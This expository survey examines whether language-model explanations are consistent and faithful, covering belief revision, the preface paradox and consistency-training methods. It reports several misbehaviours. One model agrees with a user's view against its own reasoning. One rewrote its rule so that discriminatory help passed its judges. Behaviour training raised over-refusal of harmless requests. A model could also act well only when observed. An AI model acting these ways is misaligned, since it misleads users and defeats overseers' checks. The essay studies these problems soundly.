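For the strongest models, the predictions also worked on ways of posing a decision and whole domains that the researchers had left out when fitting. The numbers therefore reflected something more general than how a model responds to one kind of prompt. For the best models, asking for the probability just once recovered over 90% of the predictive performance, so asking directly is a good way to measure their beliefs of this kind.

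Weaker models' decisions often depended on how the choice was worded. Many of these models required a higher probability to accept a bet than to screen a patient under an equivalent rule. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder don't take it as proof that the weaker models lack beliefs, since those models' decisions still varied with the hidden number, although not always on the scale the instructions called for. People may also be wary of betting on something they think is likely.

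Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful concept for predicting what highly capable models will do, at least in one-off decisions about a yes-or-no fact. They leave open whether the models really have beliefs, and note that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they do. The results are strong evidence for belief on an account like Dennett's, where being predictable in this way is most of what it takes to be a believer, but weaker evidence if a belief has to be a particular kind of state inside the network.

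All 16 prompts told the model to reason before it answered, but Smolin and Wilder scored only the final answers. If a model said that a patient probably had kidney disease because he was 70, the hidden number would describe how strongly the model believed that he had the disease, but it would not show whether his age was the reason.

A smaller experiment tested the reasons more directly. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, now asking for a probability. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Since the case and the instructions were the same, that part of the variation must have come from the written reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show which statements in it were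 responsible.

### Affirming a statement and having used it

Newer models seem more consistent than older ones in their statements about the world, but the evidence comes mostly from comparisons within individual studies. The 69.5% that Hase and colleagues found for paraphrases can't be compared directly with the 80% to 95% that Smolin and Wilder found for ordering cases, because the figures measure different things. Within Smolin and Wilder's study, more capable models were clearly more coherent. In the study by Mancoridis and colleagues, the reasoning models stood by their own examples far more often than GPT-4o did, although DeepSeek R1 was no better at applying the concepts it had defined.

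Consistently affirming a statement doesn't show that it was the reason for an earlier answer. WT5 could have affirmed that a dirt bike is a motorbike however the question was phrased, and still have chosen "entailment" through a shortcut based on wording. The network in the ice example even affirmed an argument while denying its conclusion. Models affirm most well-known truths, so a true and familiar reason almost always passes the re-asking test.

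A failed test isn't conclusive about the reason either. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment suggests that a model's degree of belief can depend on what it has just written, and a fresh conversation removes that text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't later stand by the date it gave for *Puratchikkaaran*, but the date may still have influenced its original answer. The failure does show that the explanation was a poor guide to what the model would say next.

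To find out whether a premise mattered, someone has to change it and ask the original question again. Tafjord and colleagues imagine a user who asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. Entailer says yes, because a penny is made of copper and copper is magnetic. The user replies that copper is not magnetic, and given this correction, Entailer says that a magnet can't attract a penny. If a chat model did the same, its answer would at least depend on what it took to be true of copper. But the correction also hints that the first answer was wrong, so a careful experimenter would also try an equally discouraging but irrelevant correction, such as that pennies are not silver.

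## What would consistency require?

Entailer passed one test of consistency when it changed its answer about the penny after the user's correction. Some tests are easier and others harder, so calling a model consistent means little unless we say which tests it has to pass.

*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of inconsistency. When asked "Can sparrows fly?", a model explains that all birds can fly, but when asked "Can penguins fly?", it answers no. The table lists six requirements for consistency, roughly from weakest to strongest, and uses this example to show how such a model could fail each one.

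| Requirement | Test | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No two explanations contradict each other in the same context | Collect the explanations and compare every pair | "All birds can fly" and "Some birds cannot fly" |
| Answers follow from the general reasons the model gives | Ask related questions that the reason settles | The model says that penguins cannot fly |
| Reasons survive rewording | Ask the same question in other words | Asked whether sparrows are capable of flight, the model says that they are among the few birds that are |
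| All the statements are jointly consistent | Look for a possible situation in which every statement is true | "All birds can fly", "Penguins are birds" and "Penguins cannot fly" |
| The model resolves a conflict once someone points it out, and changes the answers that depended on what it gave up | Point out the conflict, then ask further questions | The model withdraws "all birds can fly" but still says that ostriches can fly because they are birds |
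| The stated reason is the one the model used | Change whether the reason applies | The model gives the same answer about an unfamiliar animal whether or not the prompt calls it a bird |

The rewording test shouldn't require the same reason every time, because a model may have several good reasons for one answer. A model should pass as long as it doesn't deny, under one wording of the question, a reason it gave under another.

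Checking statements in pairs can miss an inconsistency in the whole set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a set of statements is consistent if there is a possible world in which all of them are true. Any two of the three penguin statements can be true together. If all birds can fly and penguins are birds, then penguins can fly. If all birds can fly and penguins cannot, then penguins aren't birds. If penguins are birds and cannot fly, then some birds cannot fly. Each of these situations is possible, but there is no possible world in which all three statements are true.

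The searches by Camburu et al. and Jang et al. compared explanations two at a time, so they would have missed this conflict. People notice it at once in the sparrow and penguin answers because they add "Penguins are birds" themselves.

The requirements are only roughly ordered. A model could meet the last one and fail the first if it used "all birds can fly" to decide about sparrows, used "not all birds can fly" to decide about penguins, and truthfully reported its reason each time.

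### Three ways to repair the sparrow answer

At least three changes would remove the conflict. The wording of the first two reasons below is invented.

| Repair | Reason given for sparrows | Can penguins fly? | Is it all true? | What a reader would expect the model to say about ostriches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the reason | "A sparrow's wings are strong enough to lift it" | no | yes | can't tell |
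| Qualify the reason | "Most birds can fly, and sparrows are no exception" | no | yes | probably that they can fly |
| Change the penguin answer | "All birds can fly" | yes | no | that they can fly |

(The model could also deny that penguins are birds.)

All three repairs make the model consistent, and the false one makes it the most predictable. Chen, Singh and colleagues illustrate their method with the false one. They created training data by having a language model answer related questions in line with the first explanation, and their example is "all birds can fly so penguins can fly".

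Philosophers and logicians study such choices in the theory of belief revision. Its central problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that logic alone can't tell us which belief to give up. The best-known version is AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It represents a change of mind as two steps:

$$B * p = (B \div \neg p) + p$$

Here $B$ is the set of beliefs and $p$ is the new statement. The first step, $\div\, \neg p$, removes enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply that $p$ is false. The second adds $p$ and everything that follows from it. To accept that penguins cannot fly, the model must first give up either "all birds can fly" or "penguins are birds", and the formula doesn't determine which.

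W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian recommended giving up as few beliefs as possible. That rule can favour the wrong correction. If a model had written "all birds can fly" in a hundred explanations and denied only once that penguins can fly, the smallest change that made it consistent would be to say that penguins can fly. The fact that penguins cannot fly rules out that correction.

If the model withdraws its reason, it may also have to withdraw its answer about sparrows. Gärdenfors distinguished two views on this. On a coherence theory, the model can keep its answer, because the answer conflicts with nothing else it says. On a foundations theory, a believer should give up any belief that has lost its justification, so the model would need another reason for saying that sparrows can fly.

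The foundations theory suits a self-explaining model better, because the model's explanation presents the answer as based on the reason. If the model drops the reason but remains just as confident in the answer, that is some evidence that the answer was never based on it.

A qualified reason, such as "most birds can fly", supports the claim that sparrows can fly without guaranteeing it. The encyclopedia calls such reasoning defeasible and gives the example of Sophia, who sees her thermometer read 85° Fahrenheit and concludes that it is warm enough to eat in the garden. She drops that conclusion when she learns that the thermometer was above the oven, but her first inference was still reasonable. A model that reasons this way can treat penguins as an exception without contradicting itself, but readers can't tell from its explanation which other birds it treats as exceptions.

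### A function for scoring several answers together

Developers usually train a model by scoring each output separately. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method misses many faults. For example, when a model tells each user what that user wants to hear, every reply may look reasonable, and the fault appears only when someone compares the replies.

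They therefore propose a consistency function $\phi$ that scores several inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the model's outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ together:

$$\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n}) = \mathbf{1}\left[R(x_{1:n}) \rightarrow S(y_{1:n})\right] - 1$$

$R$ is a relation that may hold between the inputs, and $S$ is the relation that the outputs must have if it does. The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so consistent outputs score 0 and inconsistent ones score −1. If $R$ doesn't hold, the function requires nothing of the outputs, and they score 0. Because a model's replies vary, the aim is to bring the average score as close to 0 as possible:

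$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{1:n} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{1:n})}\left[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})\right]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$.

For the birds, the inputs could be "Can sparrows fly?", "Are penguins birds?" and "Can penguins fly?" $S$ then fails only if the first reply says that all birds can fly, the second says that penguins are birds and the third says that penguins cannot fly. Suppose the model does these things in 60%, 98% and 95% of its replies (invented figures). The average score is

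$$-(0.60 \times 0.98 \times 0.95) \approx -0.56$$

Any of the three repairs would raise it to 0, so the function has no preference between them either.

For the rewording test, $R$ holds when two questions have the same meaning, and $S$ requires answers with the same meaning. Pres and colleagues call this invariance. In other cases, a change to the input should produce a matching change in the output, which they call equivariance. For example, swapping X and Y in "Is X longer than Y?" should reverse the answer, as long as the lengths differ.

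They also treat the effects of learning a new fact as equivariance. In their example, a model that learns the false "fact" that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period.

Their rule for such cases is that contradictory statements should receive contradictory verdicts. Taken literally, this is too strict, and the rule should only forbid accepting both statements. "All birds can fly" and "No birds can fly" can't both be true, but both are false, and a model that correctly rejected both would score −1.

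Pres and colleagues distinguish two levels of consistency. At the instance level, the outputs answer separate questions, and none describes the model. At the meta level, one output describes how the model behaves on other inputs, as in "I would refuse this request but not that one".

An explanation can make claims about both the world and the model's decision. For example, a model might say that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly. The claim that all birds can fly has to agree with the model's answer about penguins. The explanation also implies that the model gave its answer because sparrows are birds, and this has to agree with its answers about animals that aren't birds. To test a chain of thought, Pres and colleagues propose changing the factor it presents as decisive, then checking whether the model's answers to the original and changed prompts are both what its reasoning implies.

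A model can also become consistent at the meta level in more than one way. Suppose a model says that religion plays no part in its loan decisions but approves applicants of one religion more often. It could change its decisions to fit that description, or change the description to admit that religion matters. Either change would make the model consistent, but only the first would be fair to the applicants.

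### Why full consistency is too much to ask

With $n$ statements that can each be true or false, there are $2^n$ possible combinations, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 statements. Checking one combination is easy, but finding out whether any combination fits a set of logical constraints is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves every case quickly. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, cite this difficulty as a reason why nobody can easily test a large body of text for coherence.

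Comparing statements in small groups takes less computation but can miss conflicts. A thousand statements contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and a conflict may involve four or more statements. The worst case isn't typical, since the solver that Kassner and colleagues used handled hundreds of statements at a time. But those statements all concerned a single question, and a chat model has no fixed list of statements to check.

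Even with unlimited computing power, full consistency may be the wrong goal. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in her new book. Readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes that this one contains some, and says so in the preface. Each of her beliefs is reasonable, but they can't all be true.

If the book has 1,000 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. She should therefore be almost certain that the book contains a mistake, and she isn't just being modest when she says so in the preface.

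A language model is in the same position. If asked whether some of its answers are wrong, it should answer yes, which contradicts the rest of its answers taken together. Training that removed every inconsistency could make the model claim that it never makes mistakes.

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox is a precise version of the same problem. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, the chance that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999. If any probability below 1 is high enough to justify belief, this one seems to be, so we may believe that ticket 1 will lose. The same reasoning applies to every other ticket. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, but we know that one will.

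A stricter standard of belief doesn't avoid the paradox unless it demands certainty. If we believe whatever has a probability of at least 99%, a lottery with 100 tickets produces the paradox, and a larger lottery does the same for any higher threshold below 100%. *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) recounts Kyburg's reply to those who would believe only what is certain, that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world.

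Kyburg concluded that someone can reasonably believe two statements without being committed to believing the two combined as one statement. He called the opposite view "conjunctivitis". In 1965, Makinson tentatively concluded that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not, so she would have to change something. By 2012, he accepted that keeping an inconsistent set can be rational.

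Degrees of confidence let us describe both cases without a contradiction. Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* defines probabilism as the view that a person's degrees of confidence should fit a probability distribution. The author can be 99% confident of each statement and almost certain that one of them is wrong. The lottery player can be 99.9999% confident that each ticket will lose and certain that one will win. The contradiction arises only when someone treats high confidence as outright belief. Hawthorne and Bovens's *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* (1999) uses versions of both paradoxes to work out how degrees of confidence are related to outright belief.

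Degrees of confidence also show why the penguin conflict is worse than the author's. Makinson explains that when we combine statements, the chance that the combination is false is at most the sum of the chances that each statement is false. If $k$ statements can't all be true, their combination is certainly false, so those chances must add up to at least 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - P(s_i)\right) \ge 1, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P(s_i) \le 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

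For the lottery, $k$ is 1,000,001, so the average confidence can be as high as 0.999999. For the three statements about penguins, it can't exceed two thirds, so a model that is 95% confident in each is incoherent even if it never claims certainty.

Makinson suggests tolerating a known inconsistency when even the smallest conflicting group of beliefs is large and removing the conflict would involve a lot of work or loss. The author would have to check her entire book again or cut most of it. The bird conflict involves three sentences, and a model can fix it by changing one word.

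Graded confidence helps less with explanations than with answers, because explanations rarely include a probability. "All birds can fly" expresses no doubt, so a model that is only fairly confident of it overstates its confidence by writing it.

### Why consistency is too little

A model can avoid contradictions by giving vague explanations. "Sparrows can fly because of their biology" and "Penguins cannot fly because of their biology" are both true and don't conflict, but neither would help a reader predict anything about ostriches. Simulation precision can't penalise such explanations, because its formula divides by zero when an explanation settles no related questions. Any measure of consistency therefore needs to be paired with a measure of content, such as the number and variety of questions the explanations settle.

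A model can also be specific, consistent and wrong. A model that said all birds can fly, and consistently applied this to penguins, ostriches and kiwis, would pass the first five tests. When Chen, Singh and colleagues trained a model to be more consistent, its gains in consistency on different datasets were almost uncorrelated with its gains in accuracy (correlation 0.001).

Consistent mistakes are at least easier to find, as with the person who had the wrong syllable count for haikus. Someone who knows that the model's general reason is wrong about penguins can guess that it is wrong about kiwis too.

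### Objections from the position paper

Pres and colleagues want to remove particular kinds of inconsistency, but they don't think developers should make models perfectly consistent. They also reply to several objections.

One objection is that the framework only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to decide which inputs are related and what the relation requires. The framework's proponents reply that recognising a contradiction is much easier than producing consistent answers, and that language models can do much of the judging. This is convincing for "A family is a group of people" and its denial, but less convincing for pairs such as "Biker and man are different" and "A biker is a man", or for conflicts spread over many statements.

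They accept that a model might satisfy the function by giving overcautious, empty answers. To prevent this, they propose rewarding consistency alongside helpfulness and specificity, or adding the consistency reward late in training while limiting how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour.

Consistency might also make a model rigid where it should adapt to the context. The researchers leave this as an open empirical question, but argue that in high-stakes uses, consistent explanations may be worth some loss of accuracy. A related worry is that larger, more general machine learning systems have often overtaken designs with built-in structure. The researchers answer that their method puts the structure into the evaluation of outputs and does not change the network's design.

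A further objection, about safety, is that people judging whether an explanation is consistent with a model's behaviour may wrongly accept a persuasive one, as readers did with the plausible explanations discussed earlier. Pres and colleagues advise using human feedback sparingly and not treating it as the gold standard.

The other safety objection is that strong pressure to be consistent might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, including a sense of when developers are testing it. A model with bad aims could use that picture to behave well when observed and pursue its aims at other times.

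They reply that a deceptive strategy is harder to keep up across many varied tests, and that a model trained to explain itself faithfully might report its intention to deceive. The second point assumes that training has made the model's explanations faithful, which is the hardest thing to achieve. If the training rewarded only explanations that fit the observed behaviour, a model that behaved well whenever it was observed could pass with a false account of its aims.

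### Do norms of coherence apply to language models?

We criticise people for contradicting themselves, but it isn't obvious that the same criticism makes sense for a model. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks a norm of rationality that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such norms apply to it.

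Their argument begins with the claim that being false is enough to make a belief defective. Imagination is different, since there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. Truth is therefore the standard for beliefs but not for everything that represents the world.

If a model is trained only to predict text, the standard for its internal states is how well they help it predict, rather than how accurate they are. An inaccurate picture of the world meets that standard if it predicts the text better than an accurate one. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs. They add that its training text is full of contradictions, so requiring the model to be coherent would conflict with its task.

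Further training can change this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's replies, and developers use the ratings to adjust the model. If the ratings reward truthfulness, the internal states that produce the replies acquire the function of being true and can count as beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so a norm of coherence applies. Connecting a model to a camera, or selecting its training text for truth, might have the same effect.

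To extend the argument to degrees of confidence, they define a model's confidence in a statement $p$ from its reply to "Is it the case that $p$?":

$$\mathrm{cr}(p) = \frac{\mathrm{as}(p)}{\mathrm{as}(p) + \mathrm{ds}(p)}$$

Here $\mathrm{as}(p)$ is the total probability of replies that agree, such as "yes" or "indeed", and $\mathrm{ds}(p)$ is the total probability of replies that disagree. A model that says yes with probability 0.6, no with probability 0.2 and something evasive otherwise has a confidence of 0.75. The definition doesn't work for a model that can lie.

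Suppose a model's confidence is 0.7 that dirt bikes are motorbikes and 0.6 that they aren't. The Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, adds the squared differences between each confidence and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Changing the confidences to 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, gives a better (lower) score whether or not dirt bikes are motorbikes.

| Confidence in the statement and its denial | Score if dirt bikes are motorbikes | Score if they aren't |
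|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that when degrees of confidence break the laws of probability, there is always another set that would be more accurate whatever turns out to be true. Anyone who aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to obey those laws, and Hofweber and colleagues conclude that this reason also applies to models trained to be truthful.

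The argument is weakest for models trained only on text. Predicting contradictory text allows a model to have contradictory internal states but doesn't require it to. A model could coherently represent that some writers call dirt bikes motorbikes and others don't, and use this to predict what each will write.

The step from ratings to truth is also doubtful. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may tie a model only to what the raters believe. Explanations raise a further problem because a rater can usually check whether a reason sounds right but not whether the model used it. The argument also leaves unclear whether training WT5 on human-written explanations made truth the standard for its reasons.

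Developers train many reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which a program can check. This ties the final answer to truth more firmly than rewards based on a rater's opinion would, but it rewards the reasoning only for leading to the right answer. For these models, the argument supports a norm of coherence more strongly for answers than for reasons.

A system can be defective because it contradicts itself, even if no norm of rationality applies to it. A railway timetable has no beliefs, but passengers can fairly complain if it lists two departure times for the same train. Users who rely on a model's explanations can demand consistency on the same grounds.

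Hofweber and colleagues exempt the models of 2024 from norms about how to change beliefs in response to evidence, because it was unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. That reason is weaker for current models that search the web and answer from what they find. Hofweber and colleagues still hold that once a model trained for truthfulness has changed, by whatever means, its new beliefs ought to be coherent. This supports requiring that a change carry through to the answers that depend on it.

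It is difficult to test whether any model responds to these norms. A chat model that contradicts itself may have failed to be rational, or it may have accurately learned contradictory training text. To separate the two, researchers trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, and the researchers take this as evidence that norms of rationality have an effect. But a model that had only learned to predict its text would show the same pattern. When the researchers tested how the model revised its beliefs, the results fell far short of what probability theory requires.

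## Can training make a model's reasons consistent?

After finding the dirt bike contradiction, Jang and colleagues tried to reduce such contradictions by adding facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, to the model's input. Their search then found contradictions for 2.42% of the e-SNLI inputs with NILE, down from 3.13%, and for 11.45% with WT5-base, down from 12.88%. They report that the facts prevented 58% of the contradictions and that about 20% of the remaining ones were new. Together, these two figures would mean that the total fell by almost half, which is much more than the drop in either model's rate, so they can't cover all the inputs used to calculate those rates.

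Added facts can help only where the database covers the disputed claim, and this method doesn't reward consistency. Later researchers trained models for it directly. Such training can change the reasons, the answers or both, and a higher consistency score doesn't show which of these changed.

### Training on consistent examples

In explanation-consistency finetuning, a method from Chen, Singh and colleagues, GPT-4 takes a question and its explanation and writes related questions whose answers follow from the explanation. Claude 2 then answers the new questions and explains its answers, with instructions to stay consistent with the first explanation. The researchers used these examples to train Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model.

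They measured consistency as simulation precision, with a language model predicting the answers in place of a human reader.

| Average score (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency on related questions, four training datasets | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Consistency on related questions, seven unseen datasets | 76.1 | 79.4 |
| Consistency on reworded questions, seven unseen datasets | 73.7 | 77.1 |
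| Accuracy, four training datasets | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Accuracy, seven unseen datasets | 66.5 | 68.8 |

Consistency on related questions rose for all eleven datasets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points on three of the unseen datasets. Most of the gain in consistency on the unseen datasets came from questions that the model answered correctly (a relative gain of 5.8%, against 0.8% for questions it answered incorrectly).

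Training can raise the consistency score by changing the model's explanation or by changing its answers to related questions. When asked whether *The Flash* would get a fourth season, the untrained model explained that TV shows typically end after three seasons. This overgeneralisation predicted none of its answers to the related questions, and training replaced it with a more precise explanation. When asked whether *Age of Ultron* came after *Winter Soldier*, the model gave the two release years both before and after training, but its consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because its answers to the related questions changed.

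The second change was probably an improvement, since the release years were correct and the answers now followed from them. But nothing in the training data shows whether the first explanation is true, so the method can also teach a model false claims, such as that penguins fly.

Much of the gain may also have come from the stronger models. When Llama 2 was trained on data it had generated itself from StrategyQA, its consistency rose by 4.4% in relative terms, compared with 10.3% when GPT-4 and Claude 2 generated the data. A weaker model may write worse examples, so this difference doesn't prove that Llama 2 learned its reasons from the other models. Llama 2's accuracy also fell by 5.4% when it was trained on its own data, so the method can make a model more consistent but less accurate.

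### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model's reasoning for helping a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answers. In their main experiments, they add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". The simulator reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts how the first model would answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

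When the reasoning fails, the model being trained rewrites it to say openly that the cue influenced the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. The rewritten reasoning $r^+$ with its answer $y^+$ becomes a positive example, and the original $r^-$ with $y^-$ becomes a negative one. For a question $x$, the loss is

$$L = -R\log p_\theta(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda R\log\left(1 - p_\theta(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\right)$$

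The first term makes the good reasoning more probable and the second makes the bad reasoning less probable, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.4. The factor $R$ depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone. The tiny number $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite.

This loss doesn't penalise the model for following the cue. In one test question, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the donut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. If she leaves out her opinion, GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model, answers that it was wrong, but if she includes it, the model agrees with her. Before training, the model reasoned in the version with her opinion that the act was minor and perhaps rude. After training, it first argued that the act was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and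 still answered that it wasn't wrong.

A good explanation has to admit the influence of a cue when there is one and not claim it otherwise. Hase and Potts combine the two in one score:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers caught} \times (1 - \text{share of false alarms})}$$

On SNLI questions, the simulator detected 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. If the false alarm rate were exactly 3%, the score would have risen from 34% to 92%. Across four datasets, the score rose by 31 to 48 points. A simulator that saw only the answers hardly improved, so the change was in the reasoning.

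Asking for honest reasoning worked less well than training. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B several prompts, one of which described the test itself, and the best scored 25 points below training. Telling GPT-OSS-120B to reason for longer made almost no difference. They also tried reinforcement learning without the rewriting step, so the model had to find faithful reasoning on its own. This method took over ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two, and its score on cues not used in training levelled off at about 67%, compared with 81% for rewriting.

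The training barely helped with cues against an option, such as a comment in the prompt marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score on these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while its score on cues in favour of an option rose from 34% to 72%. If the model had learned to report whatever influenced it, its score should have risen substantially on both kinds of cue.

The trained model must have some information about when a cue matters, because it rarely attributes its answer to a cue that didn't change it. A model is probably easier to sway on questions that are hard for it, so it could learn to report an influence whenever a persuasive cue accompanies a hard question, without observing its own decision.

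In a second set of experiments, closer to the contradictions in e-SNLI, a language model wrote ordinary related questions. The researchers kept those on which the simulator disagreed with the tested model about the right answer, so that the simulator had to rely on the reasoning. The gains were around 2 points. The advantage of seeing the reasoning rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 on questions about justice. On law questions and everyday moral questions, the simulator improved just as much without the reasoning, so training had made the answers more predictable without improving the reasons. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, there was no gain. Training on cues didn't carry over to these ordinary questions.

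When a question contains a cue, the researchers know in advance what a faithful explanation must mention, but nobody knows this for an ordinary question, such as one about dirt bikes. The rewriting step also succeeded less often on ordinary questions (70% to 80% of the time, compared with almost 100% for questions with a cue).

### Changing the rule or changing the behaviour

In *Self-CTRL*, the researchers can choose which side of an inconsistency to train. The model describes how it handles some kind of request, and in a separate conversation it handles one. A function $\phi$ scores how well the description $e$ fits the behaviour $b$. Leaving out the prompts, the two losses are

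$$L_{\text{expl}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(e,b)\log p_\theta(e)\right], \qquad L_{\text{beh}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(e,b)\log p_\theta(b)\right]$$

Explanation training makes the model more likely to give descriptions that fit its behaviour, while behaviour training makes it more likely to behave in ways that fit its descriptions. Mixed training gives equal weight to each.

The cleanest experiment needs no judge. A language model learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. For half of the coins it also learned to state that chance, and for the other half it saw only sequences of flips. Explanation training then rewarded it for stating a chance $p$ that fitted its own flips. If a share $h$ of the flips are heads, the reward per flip is

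$$h\ln p + (1-h)\ln(1-p)$$

If a model simulating a coin flip outputs heads 60% of the time, stating a 0.6 probability of heads gives it an average log score of −0.67, and stating 0.9 gives −0.98. The average is highest when the model states 0.6.

The researchers set aside ten coins whose chances the model had never learned to state. They used $R^2$ to measure how well its statements matched its flips, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving every coin the average. On these ten coins, $R^2$ rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the correct chances of all the other coins reached 0.62, so the model's own flips were about as useful for training as the right answers. Ten coins is a small sample, but no teacher or judge could have supplied this result. The result doesn't show whether the model was reporting its own tendency or remembering its training data, because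 the two were nearly the same.

The second experiment used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and requests that a model might refuse. The model wrote a rule of a few sentences describing what it would and would not write for a category of requests. Copies of the same model, prompted with different ethical theories, then judged whether its replies followed the rule.

At first the model tended to settle on rules such as "be safe", which fit almost any reply. To counter this, the researchers required each rule to specify what the model would refuse, what it would write and under what conditions. They also penalised refusals that the rule didn't require.

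Explanation training made the rules far more predictive. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 400 borderline requests and predicted which ones the model would refuse. The normalised gain from reading the rules rose from −0.09, meaning that they had made Gemini's predictions worse, to 0.81. Behaviour training did not improve prediction (the gain was −0.29), but it cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Mixed training fell between the two, with a gain of 0.66 and 3.5% of harmful requests succeeding.

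One published example shows how explanation training achieved this. A user asks the model to read applicants' personal statements and flag those from minority backgrounds who might struggle with a university's "traditional values". The untrained model had a rule against promoting discrimination, but agreed to help. Behaviour training made it refuse. After explanation training, it still agreed to help, but its rule now prohibited things like instructions for suicide and recipes for illegal explosives. The new rule didn't mention discrimination, so all the judges found the reply consistent with it.

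The new rule describes what the model does more accurately, and a developer who read it could see the problem. But the judges check only whether a reply complies with the rule, which is easy when the rule forbids very little.

This may also have inflated another result. When Gemini wrote requests that the model should refuse under its own rule, the model refused 36% of them before explanation training and 92% after. But a rule against explosives recipes, for example, leads Gemini to ask for them, and most chat models refuse such requests anyway. The 400 borderline requests are a better test because the rule did not influence which requests Gemini wrote.

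The method also needs examples of both compliance and refusal. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that the data contained too few refusals to test the part of its rule about refusing, and a vague rule could score as well as a precise one.

### Training a model to name what it relied on

Other researchers train explanations to match a measurement of which words in the input affected the answer. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), Admoni, Amir and colleagues first measure how much each word in a question affects the probability of the model's answer. They then measure how much each word affects the probability of the explanation that follows, and compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

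$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of words and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$. If a question has four words that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for the answer and 1, 3, 2, 4 for the explanation, then $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

For each answer, the model writes five explanations, and the researchers keep the one with the highest correlation, $e^+$, and the one with the lowest, $e^-$. They train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, whose standard loss is

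$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(e^+)}{p_0(e^+)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(e^-)}{p_0(e^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better explanation over the worse one more strongly than it used to.

On a set of common-sense questions, training raised the average correlation for Llama 3.1 8B by 13%, from 0.182 to 0.206, and the lowest of the five correlations by 57%, from 0.050 to 0.079, but the correlations remained weak. Accuracy changed by less than a point. When the untrained model answered and the trained model only explained, the average still reached 0.202, so most of the gain came from the explanations. Ordinary training on the best explanations, without the worst ones for contrast, lowered the average to 0.107. Qwen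 2.5 7B showed practically no gain (the lowest of its five correlations rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087).

Methods of measuring a word's effect also give conflicting results, which is a more basic difficulty. Admoni and colleagues used two methods. One, LIME, hides random sets of words and records how the probability changes. The other adds up the network's sensitivity to each word as the input changes from blank to complete. Training with one method brought little improvement when measured with the other.

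The two methods picked the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and they shared about 60% of their top three. Two random rankings would agree just as much on average, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. So at least one of the methods must be a poor guide to which explanation is more faithful.

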